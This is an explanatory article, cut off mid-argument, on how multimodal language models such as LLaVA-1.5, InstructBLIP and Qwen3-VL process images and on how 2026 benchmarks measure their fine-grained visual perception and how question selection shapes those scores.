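# Multimodal large language models and the limits of their fine-grained vision

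## How a language model is made to take in images

A multimodal large language model, or multimodal model for short, is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph of a menu and ask what the soup costs. Work on such systems grew quickly in 2023, when two research groups released the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and OpenAI released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images. These models describe scenes fluently but get details wrong that a person would see at a glance. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) quotes a tester of Be My AI, an assistant for blind people built on GPT-4V: "It very confidently told me there was an item on a menu" that was not there. Researchers disagree about which parts of the model cause such errors, so it helps to know the parts first.

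Most open multimodal models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small patch of the image. A connector converts those vectors into a form the language model can take. The language model then reads these vectors, known as visual tokens, together with the user's question, and writes the answer.

### One image through LLaVA-1.5

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA. Later that year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) developed it into LLaVA-1.5, which uses only public data. Researchers have analyzed LLaVA-1.5 ever since.

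Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph 2,240 pixels wide and asks what is written on a sign. The encoder accepts only images of 336 by 336 pixels, so the software first shrinks the photograph, then cuts it into square patches 14 pixels on a side. Since 336 / 14 = 24, there are 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each holding 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values.

The encoder, a network from OpenAI's CLIP project, passes the patches through 24 layers. The patches exchange information within each layer, so each patch's output vector also carries some information about its surroundings. The output is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the connector, here a small network called the projector, then expands each vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, the length of the vector that the larger LLaVA-1.5 uses for a piece of text. In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix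 W, which multiplied the encoder's output Z to produce the visual tokens, H = W · Z. The projector in LLaVA-1.5 has two layers.

The 576 visual tokens then go in front of the tokens of the question, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, and the whole sequence enters Vicuna, an open language model. From here on the machinery is that of any chatbot. Vicuna computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

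$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The encoder does not receive the user's question, so a photograph yields the same 576 vectors whether the user asks about the sign or the weather. Only the language model can then select what is relevant to the question.

The other feature is the shrinking, which leaves an object 30 pixels wide in the original photograph only 30 × 336 / 2,240 = 4.5 pixels wide, about a third of the width of one patch. If the object is square, it covers roughly 20 of the patch's 196 pixels. All the model's visual information about the object comes from those 20 pixels, and the vector that describes them must also describe the rest of the patch.

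### InstructBLIP's compressed view

*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a very different connector, the Q-Former, which *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a few months earlier. The Q-Former is a small network of 188 million parameters built around a fixed set of query vectors. Training sets the values of these queries, which start out the same for every image. Each query gathers a weighted mixture of the encoder's patch vectors, and the Q-Former passes the results to the language model.

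BLIP-2 uses 32 queries of 768 numbers each, whatever the size of the image. That makes 24,576 numbers, compared with 263,168 in the encoder's output for a 224-pixel image (256 patches and one summary vector, of 1,024 numbers each). Li and colleagues call this an information bottleneck. They intended the Q-Former to pass the language model only the information most relevant to the text.

Which details of an image are relevant depends on the question, but BLIP-2's queries produce the same summary for every question. Dai and colleagues therefore fed the user's instruction into the Q-Former too, where it interacts with the queries before they draw on the image. Questions about colour and number can then yield different summaries of the same photograph. When they removed this feature from one version of the model, accuracy fell from 48.4 to 45.9 per cent on GQA, a set of questions about photographs,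 and from 70.4 to 63.4 per cent on the illustrated questions in ScienceQA.

InstructBLIP gives the language model a short summary of the image, made using the question, while LLaVA-1.5 gives it every patch regardless of the question. Answers are also easier to trace to a place in the image with LLaVA-1.5, because each visual token corresponds to one spatial patch, as Jung, Go and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Funnel*. To recover a location in InstructBLIP, they had to combine two sets of attention weights, from language model to query and from query to patch.

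The GQA scores of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP are very weak evidence about which connector is better. With 7-billion-parameter language models, LLaVA-1.5 reached 62.0 per cent and InstructBLIP reached 49.2, but the step-by-step results published by Liu and colleagues show that most of this gap comes from one change to LLaVA's training data. With a two-layer projector and 224-pixel images, LLaVA scored 47.3. Adding further question sets raised the score to 50.3, and moving to 336-pixel images raised it to 51.4. Adding GQA's own training images then raised it to 62.0.

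### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4V

OpenAI has published none of this detail for GPT-4V. According to its system card, training finished in 2022. The model first learned to predict the next word in a large collection of text and images from the internet and licensed sources. OpenAI then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours answers that human raters prefer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) adds that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, but gives no further details of its architecture, size, hardware, data or training method, citing competition and safety.

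The GPT-4V system card does not mention an encoder, a connector or a number of visual tokens. It reports that outside experts OpenAI invited to test the model found that it sometimes merged two pieces of text close together in a figure, missed characters and mathematical symbols, and failed to recognise spatial locations and colour mappings. These errors look like those of the open models, but whether they have the same cause is a guess, since nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the vectors inside GPT-4V.

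### How CLIP learns to match pictures with captions

LLaVA-1.5 uses a pretrained image encoder. The encoder is half of CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors of equal length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They used contrastive training, which adjusts the networks to score correct image-text matches above wrong ones.

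Take a batch of N images with their N captions. Let s<sub>ij</sub> be the similarity (the cosine of the angle) between the vector of image i and the vector of caption j. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, has one half for images and one for captions:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}$$

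$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}})$$

The fraction in the image half is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right caption for image i, out of all captions in the batch. The fraction in the text half is the probability it assigns to the right image for a given caption, out of all images in the batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Training adjusts τ from a starting value of 0.07.

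For example, suppose a batch has two pairs, a photograph of an owl with the caption "an owl on a branch" and a photograph of a red bus with the caption "a red bus at a stop". If both right matches have similarity 0.3, both wrong ones have similarity 0.1, and τ is 0.1, the probability of the right caption is e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88. The loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13, which is low, so CLIP has little left to learn from this batch.

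If we replace the owl with a blue bus, captioned "a blue bus at a stop", the wrong matches score nearly as high as the right ones, say 0.28. The probability of the right caption drops to 0.55 and the loss rises to 0.60. The model can reduce the loss only by encoding the colour of the bus.

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image is compared with 32,767 wrong captions. Most of these describe something else, and the broad content of the image is enough to rule them out. Some researchers add hard negatives, wrong matches that differ only slightly from the right one, so that cases like the two buses come up often. Encoding a feature that no caption mentions, and that does not help to tell captions apart, does not reduce the loss. However, LLaVA takes the grid of patch vectors, which the loss shapes only indirectly because it compares the caption with a single summary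 vector per image.

### Visual instruction tuning

CLIP can score how well a caption matches an image, but it cannot write one. To build a model that answers questions about images, Liu and colleagues developed visual instruction tuning, which trains a model on images paired with instructions and good responses. They trained the original LLaVA in two stages and left the image encoder's weights unchanged in both.

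At first, only the projector was trained, on 595,000 captioned images, until its output worked as input for a language model that had never received an image. The projector and the language model were then trained together on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and questions that require reasoning.

A text-only GPT-4 wrote these examples. For each image, it received captions written by people and a list of objects with the coordinates of boxes around them. In one case, the list included a person, a backpack and a suitcase, and the captions described people loading luggage into a car. GPT-4 wrote a question about what challenges the people face and an answer about fitting everything in. It never received the image itself, so any detail in the training answers that didn't come from the captions or boxes would have been a guess.

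The training objective is the one that language models always use. At each position in the answer, training raises the probability of the correct next token, given the image, the instruction and the answer so far. Only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss. A model's language prior is the answer it would expect from the text alone. If the question is what colour the banana is, for example, the prior is "yellow", which is probably correct. Training rewards a correct guess from the prior exactly as much as a correct reading of the image.

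LLaVA-1.5 was trained in the same two stages, with 558,000 examples in the first and 665,000 in the second. The second set included existing collections of short questions and answers, images with text to read, and descriptions of marked regions. For InstructBLIP, Dai and colleagues collected 26 datasets, trained on 13 of them, and wrote 10 to 15 instruction templates for each task. They tuned only the Q-Former, leaving the image encoder and the language model unchanged.

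Liu and colleagues also argued that a model learns to invent details when its training answers mention details it cannot make out at its input resolution. They saw far fewer invented details after raising the input to 448 pixels. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. On POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if given objects are present in an image, the higher-resolution version of LLaVA-1.5 gained at most half a point.

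### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

Papers on these models use "fine-grained" for at least three abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

Naming fine categories means identifying an object's narrow class within a broad one. Kim and Ji (2024), in *Finer*, asked models for labels at several levels, such as bird, then parrot, then owl parrot (*Strigops habroptila*). On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 almost always got the broadest level right but gave the correct species for only 1.6 per cent of the images. Even when the bird fills the frame, the task requires knowledge of species and a way to reach that knowledge from the picture.

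Reading fine details means recognizing features that are small or subtle in the image. Jung and colleagues list small text, attributes of distant objects and slight differences in state. Reading the house number on a distant door, for example, requires enough visual detail of the door but no special knowledge.

A model can tell near-identical images apart only if the difference between them changes its answer. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, made such pairs by recolouring one object in a photograph from red to blue and leaving the rest alone. The object may be a bus in plain view, so the single difference between the images need not be small. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 to compare two images and state what they share and how they differ.

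Fixing one of these problems won't necessarily fix the others. More pixels should help with the house number but will do little for a parrot that already fills the frame.

### Linking, reasoning and probes

Cross-modal linking is the step that connects what a model sees with the right words, objects and stored knowledge. A model might detect a plump green bird with an owlish face and have a full description of the owl parrot stored in its weights, yet fail to connect the two. Kim and Ji argue that something like this happens. They gave LLaVA-1.5 either a photograph of a thing or a written list of its visible attributes, together with its broader category, and asked for the exact name. The model did better with the list than with the photograph.

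This shows that the model has the knowledge. It does not quite show that the model fails to link that knowledge to the image, because the written list also supplies the visual details. A model that never detected the owlish face in the image would produce the same result.

Researchers separate these possibilities with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to test whether they contain a given fact. If a probe can name the species from the encoder's output but the full model cannot, the information reached at least that point. Kim and Ji trained probes on CLIP's vectors before and after LLaVA-1.5's projector, and accuracy was lower after it across six collections of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and other fine-grained categories. A successful probe shows only that a classifier can extract the fact, and the language model may never do so.

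Visual reasoning, which comes after seeing and linking, means working out an answer from several things in the image when no single one of them gives it. Jung and colleagues describe a chart on which 45 per cent of a group say they are confident. Asked what share is not confident, the model they tested answered 45 per cent instead of subtracting to get 55. It had read the number correctly, so a benchmark that scores only final answers would wrongly record a failure of vision.

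### What changed by 2025 and 2026

The most visible change is in input size. LLaVA-1.5 had an experimental version that cut a larger image into squares, encoded each separately and added a small view of the whole. Later models dropped the fixed size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) traces this change through Alibaba's open Qwen series, where the number of visual tokens has varied with image size since Qwen2-VL. Qwen3-VL's encoder uses 16-pixel patches, and its connector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token covering 32 by 32 pixels. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in the older Qwen2.5-VL, which uses smaller patches.

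OpenAI now publishes at least its resizing rules. OpenAI's guide for developers states that GPT-6 Astra, a model of 2026, keeps an image at its original size by default and covers it with 32-pixel patches, up to 30,000 of them. GPT-4o, from 2024, first shrinks the image until its shorter side is at most 768 pixels. Applied to a photograph of 2,240 by 1,680 pixels with an object 30 pixels wide, the rules give these figures:

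| Model | Width of the photograph after resizing | Width of the object | Tokens or patches for the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 pixels | 4.5 pixels | 576 tokens |
| GPT-4o | 1,024 pixels | 13.7 pixels | 765 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,240 pixels | 30 pixels | 3,710 patches |

The object that took up a third of a patch's width in LLaVA-1.5 is now about as wide as a whole patch. The gain is smaller than the pixel counts suggest because the patches have grown too. OpenAI still does not say how the model processes a patch.

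Some models now use features from the encoder's earlier layers as well as its final output. Early layers tend to hold simple visual features and late layers more abstract ones, so a detail present in the middle layers might be lost by the last. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes taking features from three levels of the encoder and adding them to the first three layers of the language model, a variant of a technique called DeepStack. This doesn't lengthen the sequence, because the extra features are added to existing tokens.

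Du and colleagues used their recoloured photographs to test whether the language model uses the added features from earlier layers. They gave Qwen3-VL the original image by one route and the recoloured image by the other, then asked for the object's colour. In two sizes of the model, recolouring only what came through the final-layer route changed 65 to 74 per cent of the answers, while recolouring only the added features changed none. The pattern was reversed in the original DeepStack model, where the additional tokens carry enlarged views instead of features from earlier layers. Qwen3-VL can still use the added features, however. On a synthetic task with images so blurred that accuracy fell by 50 points, supplying sharp features by the added route alone restored 48 points in the 32-billion-parameter version and 8 in the 8-billion one, so the two models had learned to use the same design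 differently.

Training has changed the most. LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen, and its projector learned from about 600,000 captions. The Qwen Team also began by training only the connector, using 67 billion tokens. It then trained the encoder, connector and language model together on roughly two trillion tokens of mixed text and images, so the loss from predicting words could change the encoder too.

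Even so, Qwen3-VL starts from an encoder and a language model that were trained separately. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) argues that joining them late forces visual signals into a space already organized for language, and reports stronger visual learning when the encoder and language model train together early. Several 2026 models partly adopt this approach. According to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), Kimi K3's encoder learned from scratch by next-token prediction, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained jointly with its own encoder. The Youtu-VL 2.0 model mixes text and images throughout its training but uses Qwen3-VL's existing encoder.

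Even when one model is trained on both images and text from scratch, the usual recipe, as *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines it, computes the loss only on text tokens, so the image features improve only as far as they help to predict words. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) instead trains the model to generate images as well as text. It found in experiments that vision needs significantly more data than language does.

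## How well current models see

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 included a photograph of a smartphone with a bulky VGA monitor plug stuck into its charging port, along with the model's explanation of why this is funny. Demonstrations like this showed that a model could make sense of a scene, but did not measure how often it would misread a detail.

Models have improved a lot since then. In *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) had 25 models describe 1,038 detailed images, such as crowded scenes, forms and app screens. Each image had about four essential facts, and a description that got any of them wrong scored zero. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 12.6 per cent, while the top model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, scored 70.1 per cent.

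Researchers disagree about how much room for improvement is left. Several groups published tests in 2026 on which the best models failed a third or more of questions that people find easy. But a team at Google found that the best models answered more than 95 per cent of easy questions correctly. Much of this disagreement probably comes from how each group chose its questions.

### Gels, floor plans and computer screens

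In *VIALS-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested models on 161 tasks that involve answering questions about scientific images. The models could run code and crop or enlarge the images. Each model attempted every task three times and got credit only when all three answers were right. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with credit for 103 tasks (64 per cent), and GPT-6 Astra got credit for 101.

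One task uses an image of a gel, in which proteins lie at different heights according to their weight. The model has to find protein spot 22 and read its weight range off the vertical axis. The right answer is 40 to 50 kilodaltons. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the reference bands, calculated a weight of about 48.7 and also answered correctly. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times, drew grids and guide lines on it, and answered 50 to 70. It seems to have read the weight at the printed label "22", which is slightly higher than the faint spot itself.

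Gemini 4 Carbon also leads Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. A score of 0 matches random guessing, and 1 is a perfect plan. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586 over 50 apartments, the same as the human baseline. GPT-5.5, one of the leaders when the test came out in May 2026, scored 0.362.

The tie with humans is only approximate, since people drew plans for just 12 of the apartments. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect to which, so a model can do well without noticing small details. People also scored well below 1, so matching them doesn't mean a model draws accurate plans.

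The results developers publish at launch mostly come from tasks that combine vision with other skills. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. Better planning could raise either score without any change in vision. Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision software, tests vision more directly. GPT-6 Astra averaged 83.4 per cent on its five vision tasks, second of 63 models, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 74.7 per cent.

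### The case that the gap is large

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for visual tasks that people learn before they can explain them. They started from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and assembled 388 puzzles that need little language or knowledge. A model might have to follow one line through a tangle, find the piece that fits a gap, or count the blocks in a stack where some are hidden.

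In January 2026, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7 per cent over three runs. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 per cent on the same puzzles. On the block-counting puzzles, the adults made no mistakes and no model scored above 20.5 per cent. Results on some other puzzles varied widely between models. In one line-following task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero.

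The evidence is weaker for the best-known claim from this work, that models see worse than small children. Chen and colleagues tested 80 children from one school on only 20 of the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds and scored about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds.

Scores have since risen. LLM Stats' *BabyVision* leaderboard lists Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 68.5 per cent. That is 26 points below the adults' score, compared with a gap of 44 points before. The leaderboard covers only four models, so it doesn't show what the best model of late 2026 would score.

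For *PerceptionBench*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined leading models' responses on 42 existing benchmarks and located the first mistake in each failed response. They grouped the perceptual mistakes under ten abilities, then built 3,000 questions that each test one ability. None of the 16 models they tested reached 60 per cent. Those results date from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models came out.

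A newer test, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), did include GPT-6 Astra. It collected 2,876 questions that ordinary adults could answer from the image alone. GPT-6 Astra came first of eight models with 65.6 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It did best at telling similar things apart (83.4 per cent) and worst at counting, where it answered 36 of 131 questions correctly (27.5 per cent), though no other model did better at counting.

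Su and colleagues describe a few questions that four leading models all failed:

- A speech bubble contains the misspelt word "cirto". All four models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts. This looks like a language prior at work.
- A panda is hidden in a pattern of zigzag stripes. The models answered cat, tiger or fox.
- A cartoon fox faces the viewer but has its eyes turned to the left. Every model answered that it was looking at the viewer.
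- A picture contains 106 rings of the same colour. GPT-6 Astra counted 56, then 78, then 121.

The ring question raises some doubt about how easy these questions are. The human reviewers had 60 seconds per question, so they would have had to count almost two rings a second while ignoring rings of other colours. The protocol called for revising or removing questions that need extensive manual counting. The other three questions fit the description "human-easy" much better.

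### The case that the gap is small

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, also wanted questions that people find easy and that make a model look foolish when it fails. Their test, from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, has 544 questions, 316 of which include an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

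The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8 per cent.

Across the 18 models, 73 per cent of wrong answers still came from errors of visual perception. The most common of these was misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of wrong answers), followed by miscounting (23 per cent). An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge from another company put the perception share at 72 per cent. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 66 per cent of failures on images to perception.

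People and models had trouble with different kinds of questions. Kelly and colleagues' human testers did best on the vision questions (84 per cent) and worst on the mathematical and rule-following ones (76 per cent), while the models averaged 83 per cent on vision and 98 per cent on mathematics and rule-following. The human scores include questions that were later removed because people often got them wrong, and the model scores cover only the final set, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

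Longer reasoning improved vision only slightly. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on their strictest measure fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent in vision. On average across all 18 models, extra reasoning helped object counting less than any other kind of question.

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8 per cent on this test with one attempt per question, and 65.6 per cent on HumanSightBench with three.

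The text-only questions in Humanity's First Exam can explain little of this difference. GPT-6 Astra failed about 103 of its 3,264 attempts, and 1,896 of the attempts were at questions with images. Even if every failure had been on a question with an image, the model would have got more than 94 per cent of those attempts right.

HumanSightBench's uneven mix of topics does not explain it either. Reading text and interpreting charts and shapes make up 71 per cent of the questions, but giving all seven categories equal weight lowers GPT-6 Astra's score only from 65.6 to 64.9.

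### One attempt, any attempt or every attempt

The benchmarks also define success differently. Suppose a model attempts a question n times and gets it right c times. Pick k of those attempts at random. The chance that at least one of them is right is called pass@k, and the chance that all of them are right is written pass^k:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

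When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal c/n, the ordinary accuracy. If a model gets a question right on five of six attempts, pass@1 is 0.83. Pass@4 is 1, since any four attempts must include a right one. Pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four attempts avoid the wrong one.

Su and colleagues used pass@3, the most lenient of these measures for three attempts, while Artificial Analysis used pass^3, the strictest. The choice of measure can hide or reveal large differences between models. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the scientific tasks in at least one of three attempts, but Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 45 per cent in all three and GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent.

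Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill. In the neon sign's family, the other questions concern different letters in different pictures. Their strictest measure requires a right answer on four attempts at each of the four questions, 16 in all. If a model gets one of six attempts wrong on a single question, the family's score falls to 0.33, even if the model never fails the other three questions. On this measure GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 per cent, although they were only about four points apart on single attempts.

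None of this explains GPT-6 Astra's two scores. HumanSightBench allows three attempts per question, which should have made it the easier test. The model's accuracy there on a single attempt is at most 65.6 per cent.

The different measures do help show whether the remaining errors are random or recur on the same questions. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are random, it will solve 99.9 per cent of questions at least once in three attempts and 73 per cent all three times. If it always fails the same tenth of the questions, both figures will be 90 per cent.

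Kelly and colleagues attribute errors mainly to slips. They conclude that the top 12 models rarely lack the underlying ability, since 11 of them solved at least one question in every family. But this is a very generous standard, because a model needs only one success in 16 attempts, spread over four questions, to pass in a family.

Their figures for single questions point towards blind spots, at least for the best model. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9 per cent of the questions at least once in four attempts and 97.5 per cent on all four. Extra attempts therefore fixed almost none of its errors, whereas they would have fixed nearly all of them if the errors had been random slips. Slips matter more for weaker models, such as GPT-6 Luna, for which the two figures are 85.4 and 60.9 per cent.

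Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same pictures. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three variants drew 11 wrong answers in total. Su and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier round of testing, where eight models all failed 461 of the 2,876 questions on all three attempts, including 62 per cent of the counting questions. These failures are probably not independent, although a faulty answer key could produce the same pattern on a few questions.

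### Who removed the easy questions

That leaves the questions themselves. The four benchmarks differ in how their designers used models and people to choose them:

| Benchmark | Role of models in choosing questions | Role of people | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, BabyVision | None described | 16 adults took the whole test | Average of three attempts | 49.7% in January 2026, later 68.5% |
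| Lin and colleagues, PerceptionBench | Past failures defined the abilities to test | Reviewers checked the questions | Accuracy | Below 60% |
| Su and colleagues, HumanSightBench | Unnamed models screened out easy questions | All three reviewers had to be right | Any of three attempts | 65.6% |
| Kelly and colleagues, Humanity's First Exam | At least one of a panel had to fail at least once | Three of four testers had to be right | One attempt | 97.8% |

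Both HumanSightBench and Humanity's First Exam therefore leave out questions that models found too easy, but the filters may differ greatly in strength.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The five ranged from GPT-5.5 to the small and cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This is a low bar. Suppose each of the five would get a certain question right 97 per cent of the time, with errors falling independently. The chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts is

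$$1 - 0.97^{20} = 0.46$$

so nearly half of such questions would get in. The filter removed questions that older models found trivial and kept plenty that they usually answered correctly. On the final test GPT-5.5 still scored 84.5 per cent. Most of the 18 models in the main results, including GPT-6 Astra, came out after the selection had ended.

The filter in HumanSightBench is harder to judge. After the human checks, Su and colleagues used models to remove "saturated" questions, which models already answered too well. They don't name the models, state the threshold or report how many questions they removed, and they acknowledge that this leaves the effect on the rankings unknown.

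The number of questions the screening removed is missing, and it matters a great deal. Suppose the screening removed one question for every question it kept, and GPT-6 Astra could answer all the removed ones. Its score on the whole pool would be (100 + 65.6) / 2 = 82.8 per cent. If the screening removed nine for every one it kept, the score would be (900 + 65.6) / 10 = 96.6 per cent, almost exactly what the model got on Humanity's First Exam. These ratios are invented, but they illustrate how a model with the same visual ability could score 65.6 per cent on a screened test and about 97 per cent on an unscreened one.

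Selection also lowers some models' scores more than others. When a designer picks questions that a model has just failed, some of those failures were due to chance, so the model's score on the chosen questions will understate its ability. Those chance failures don't bias a newer model's score, but the newer model may well share the older one's weaknesses, in which case the selected questions will be harder than average for it too.

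Selecting questions by their results affects human scores too. Kelly and colleagues' testers answered 80.3 per cent of the candidate questions correctly. The team then dropped questions that fewer than three of the four testers had solved, and audited the rest. The same testers' accuracy on the remaining questions was 90.8 per cent, a rise that came entirely from the change in questions. A fresh group would probably score somewhat lower on those questions, since some of the original testers' correct answers were also lucky.

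GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 97.8 per cent, compared with 90.8 per cent for human testers, does not prove that the model sees better than people do. The human score covers text questions as well as image questions, and only the original question in each family. The testers had no calculators or other aids, and all their mistakes on the final questions were ordinary human errors.

HumanSightBench has no human average. It includes only questions that three reviewers in a row answered correctly, so any comparison starts with people at or near 100 per cent. The reviewers could also zoom in on the original image, whereas the models answered from a single image, and this difference may affect the comparison. In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to choose and inspect crops, without altering its vision encoder. Reinforcement learning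 added about seven points to the model's PerceptionBench score.

Selecting test items can also raise scores. For PerceptionRubrics, Wei and colleagues had three strong models draft reference descriptions and correct one another's work, then discarded any image on which the models could not agree. The discarded images probably included ones that confuse models in different ways. The audit of Humanity's First Exam may have had a similar but milder effect. It removed 115 of 251 families for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults, and answers from some of the tested models helped determine what the auditors examined. If auditors look hardest at the questions that models fail, they will find more faults in those questions, and removing them will raise scores.

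BabyVision is the best evidence for a large gap because Chen and colleagues don't describe removing questions that models can solve. However, mazes, paper folding and matching shadows are a small and unusual part of what people use their eyes for, and some of the puzzles, such as picking the right unfolded cube, also require a fair amount of reasoning.

On plain questions about a clear picture, the gap between people and the strongest models of late 2026 seems fairly small. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one model had got wrong a few months earlier, so accuracy on ordinary questions of the same kind is likely to be at least as high. But HumanSightBench contains at least several hundred questions that people can answer and GPT-6 Astra can't, even in three attempts. Many of them involve counting or reading unusual text. For a task like counting seedlings in a tray, the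 27.5 per cent from HumanSightBench is therefore more relevant than the 97.8 per cent from Kelly and colleagues.

HumanSightBench, BabyVision and Humanity's First Exam all avoid questions that need specialist knowledge, so their results don't apply to naming fine categories, such as the bird species in Kim and Ji's work.

### What an unbiased test would need

To measure how often models misread images, researchers must first specify which images and which questions. One sensible choice would be to collect everything that users send to an assistant in a given month, with their consent, and draw questions from it at random.

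The researchers would still have to throw out unclear questions, but the people doing so should not know how any model had answered. People who had no part in choosing the questions would then take the test, with the same images and the same ability to zoom as the models. Each model should answer each question several times, so that the researchers can report its average accuracy, the share of questions it gets right at least once, and the share it gets right every time.

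A test made up of everyday questions wastes effort. If models get 98 per cent of them right, 2,000 questions will produce only about 40 errors to study, though that is still enough to measure the error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points either way. Designers filter out easy questions to get more errors from the same number of questions, which is reasonable if the aim is to find weaknesses or rank models.

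A compromise that takes less work would be for designers to keep filtering, but publish how many questions they removed and test every model on a random sample of the removed questions. Anyone could then estimate a model's accuracy on the original pool, as in the invented example above but with real numbers. The estimate would still be only as representative as that pool. Some of HumanSightBench's topics, for example, came from failures that its designers had already seen in models.

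Another way to avoid choosing questions by how models score on them is to generate them with a program. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) covers seven visual skills from a standard psychological test, using questions about simple shapes of varying colour and size. All the models did worse as the problems grew larger. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu similarly generated 2,612 questions about 1,758 images. A program can vary one thing at a time and produce as many new questions as needed, but results on coloured circles and triangles reveal little about how well a model will handle real images, such as a photo of a crumpled receipt.

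Researchers who checked only the final answers would miss some errors even with a perfect sample. In a preliminary study of questions that require both seeing and reasoning, Kanade and Ganu found that 29 per cent of one leading model's correct answers contained a mistake about what was in the image.

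## The view that the image encoder loses the detail

One explanation for such mistakes is that the vision encoder loses the detail. CLIP learned from short captions such as "a dog on the beach", which rarely include the direction the dog is facing. If CLIP's output leaves out that direction, the language model cannot recover it.

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. CLIP's training gives it little reason to keep details such as direction, count, viewpoint and arrangement.
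2. CLIP's output therefore lacks many of these details.
3. A language model cannot recover details that its input lacks.
4. This is why multimodal models built on CLIP get such details wrong.

Researchers often take the third step for granted. *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025), for example, states that the encoder "sets the upper limit" of what a model can perceive. Information theory supports this. Let D be a detail of the image, Z the encoder's output and A the model's answer to a fixed question. The answer depends on the image only through Z, so

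$$I(D; A) \le I(D; Z)$$

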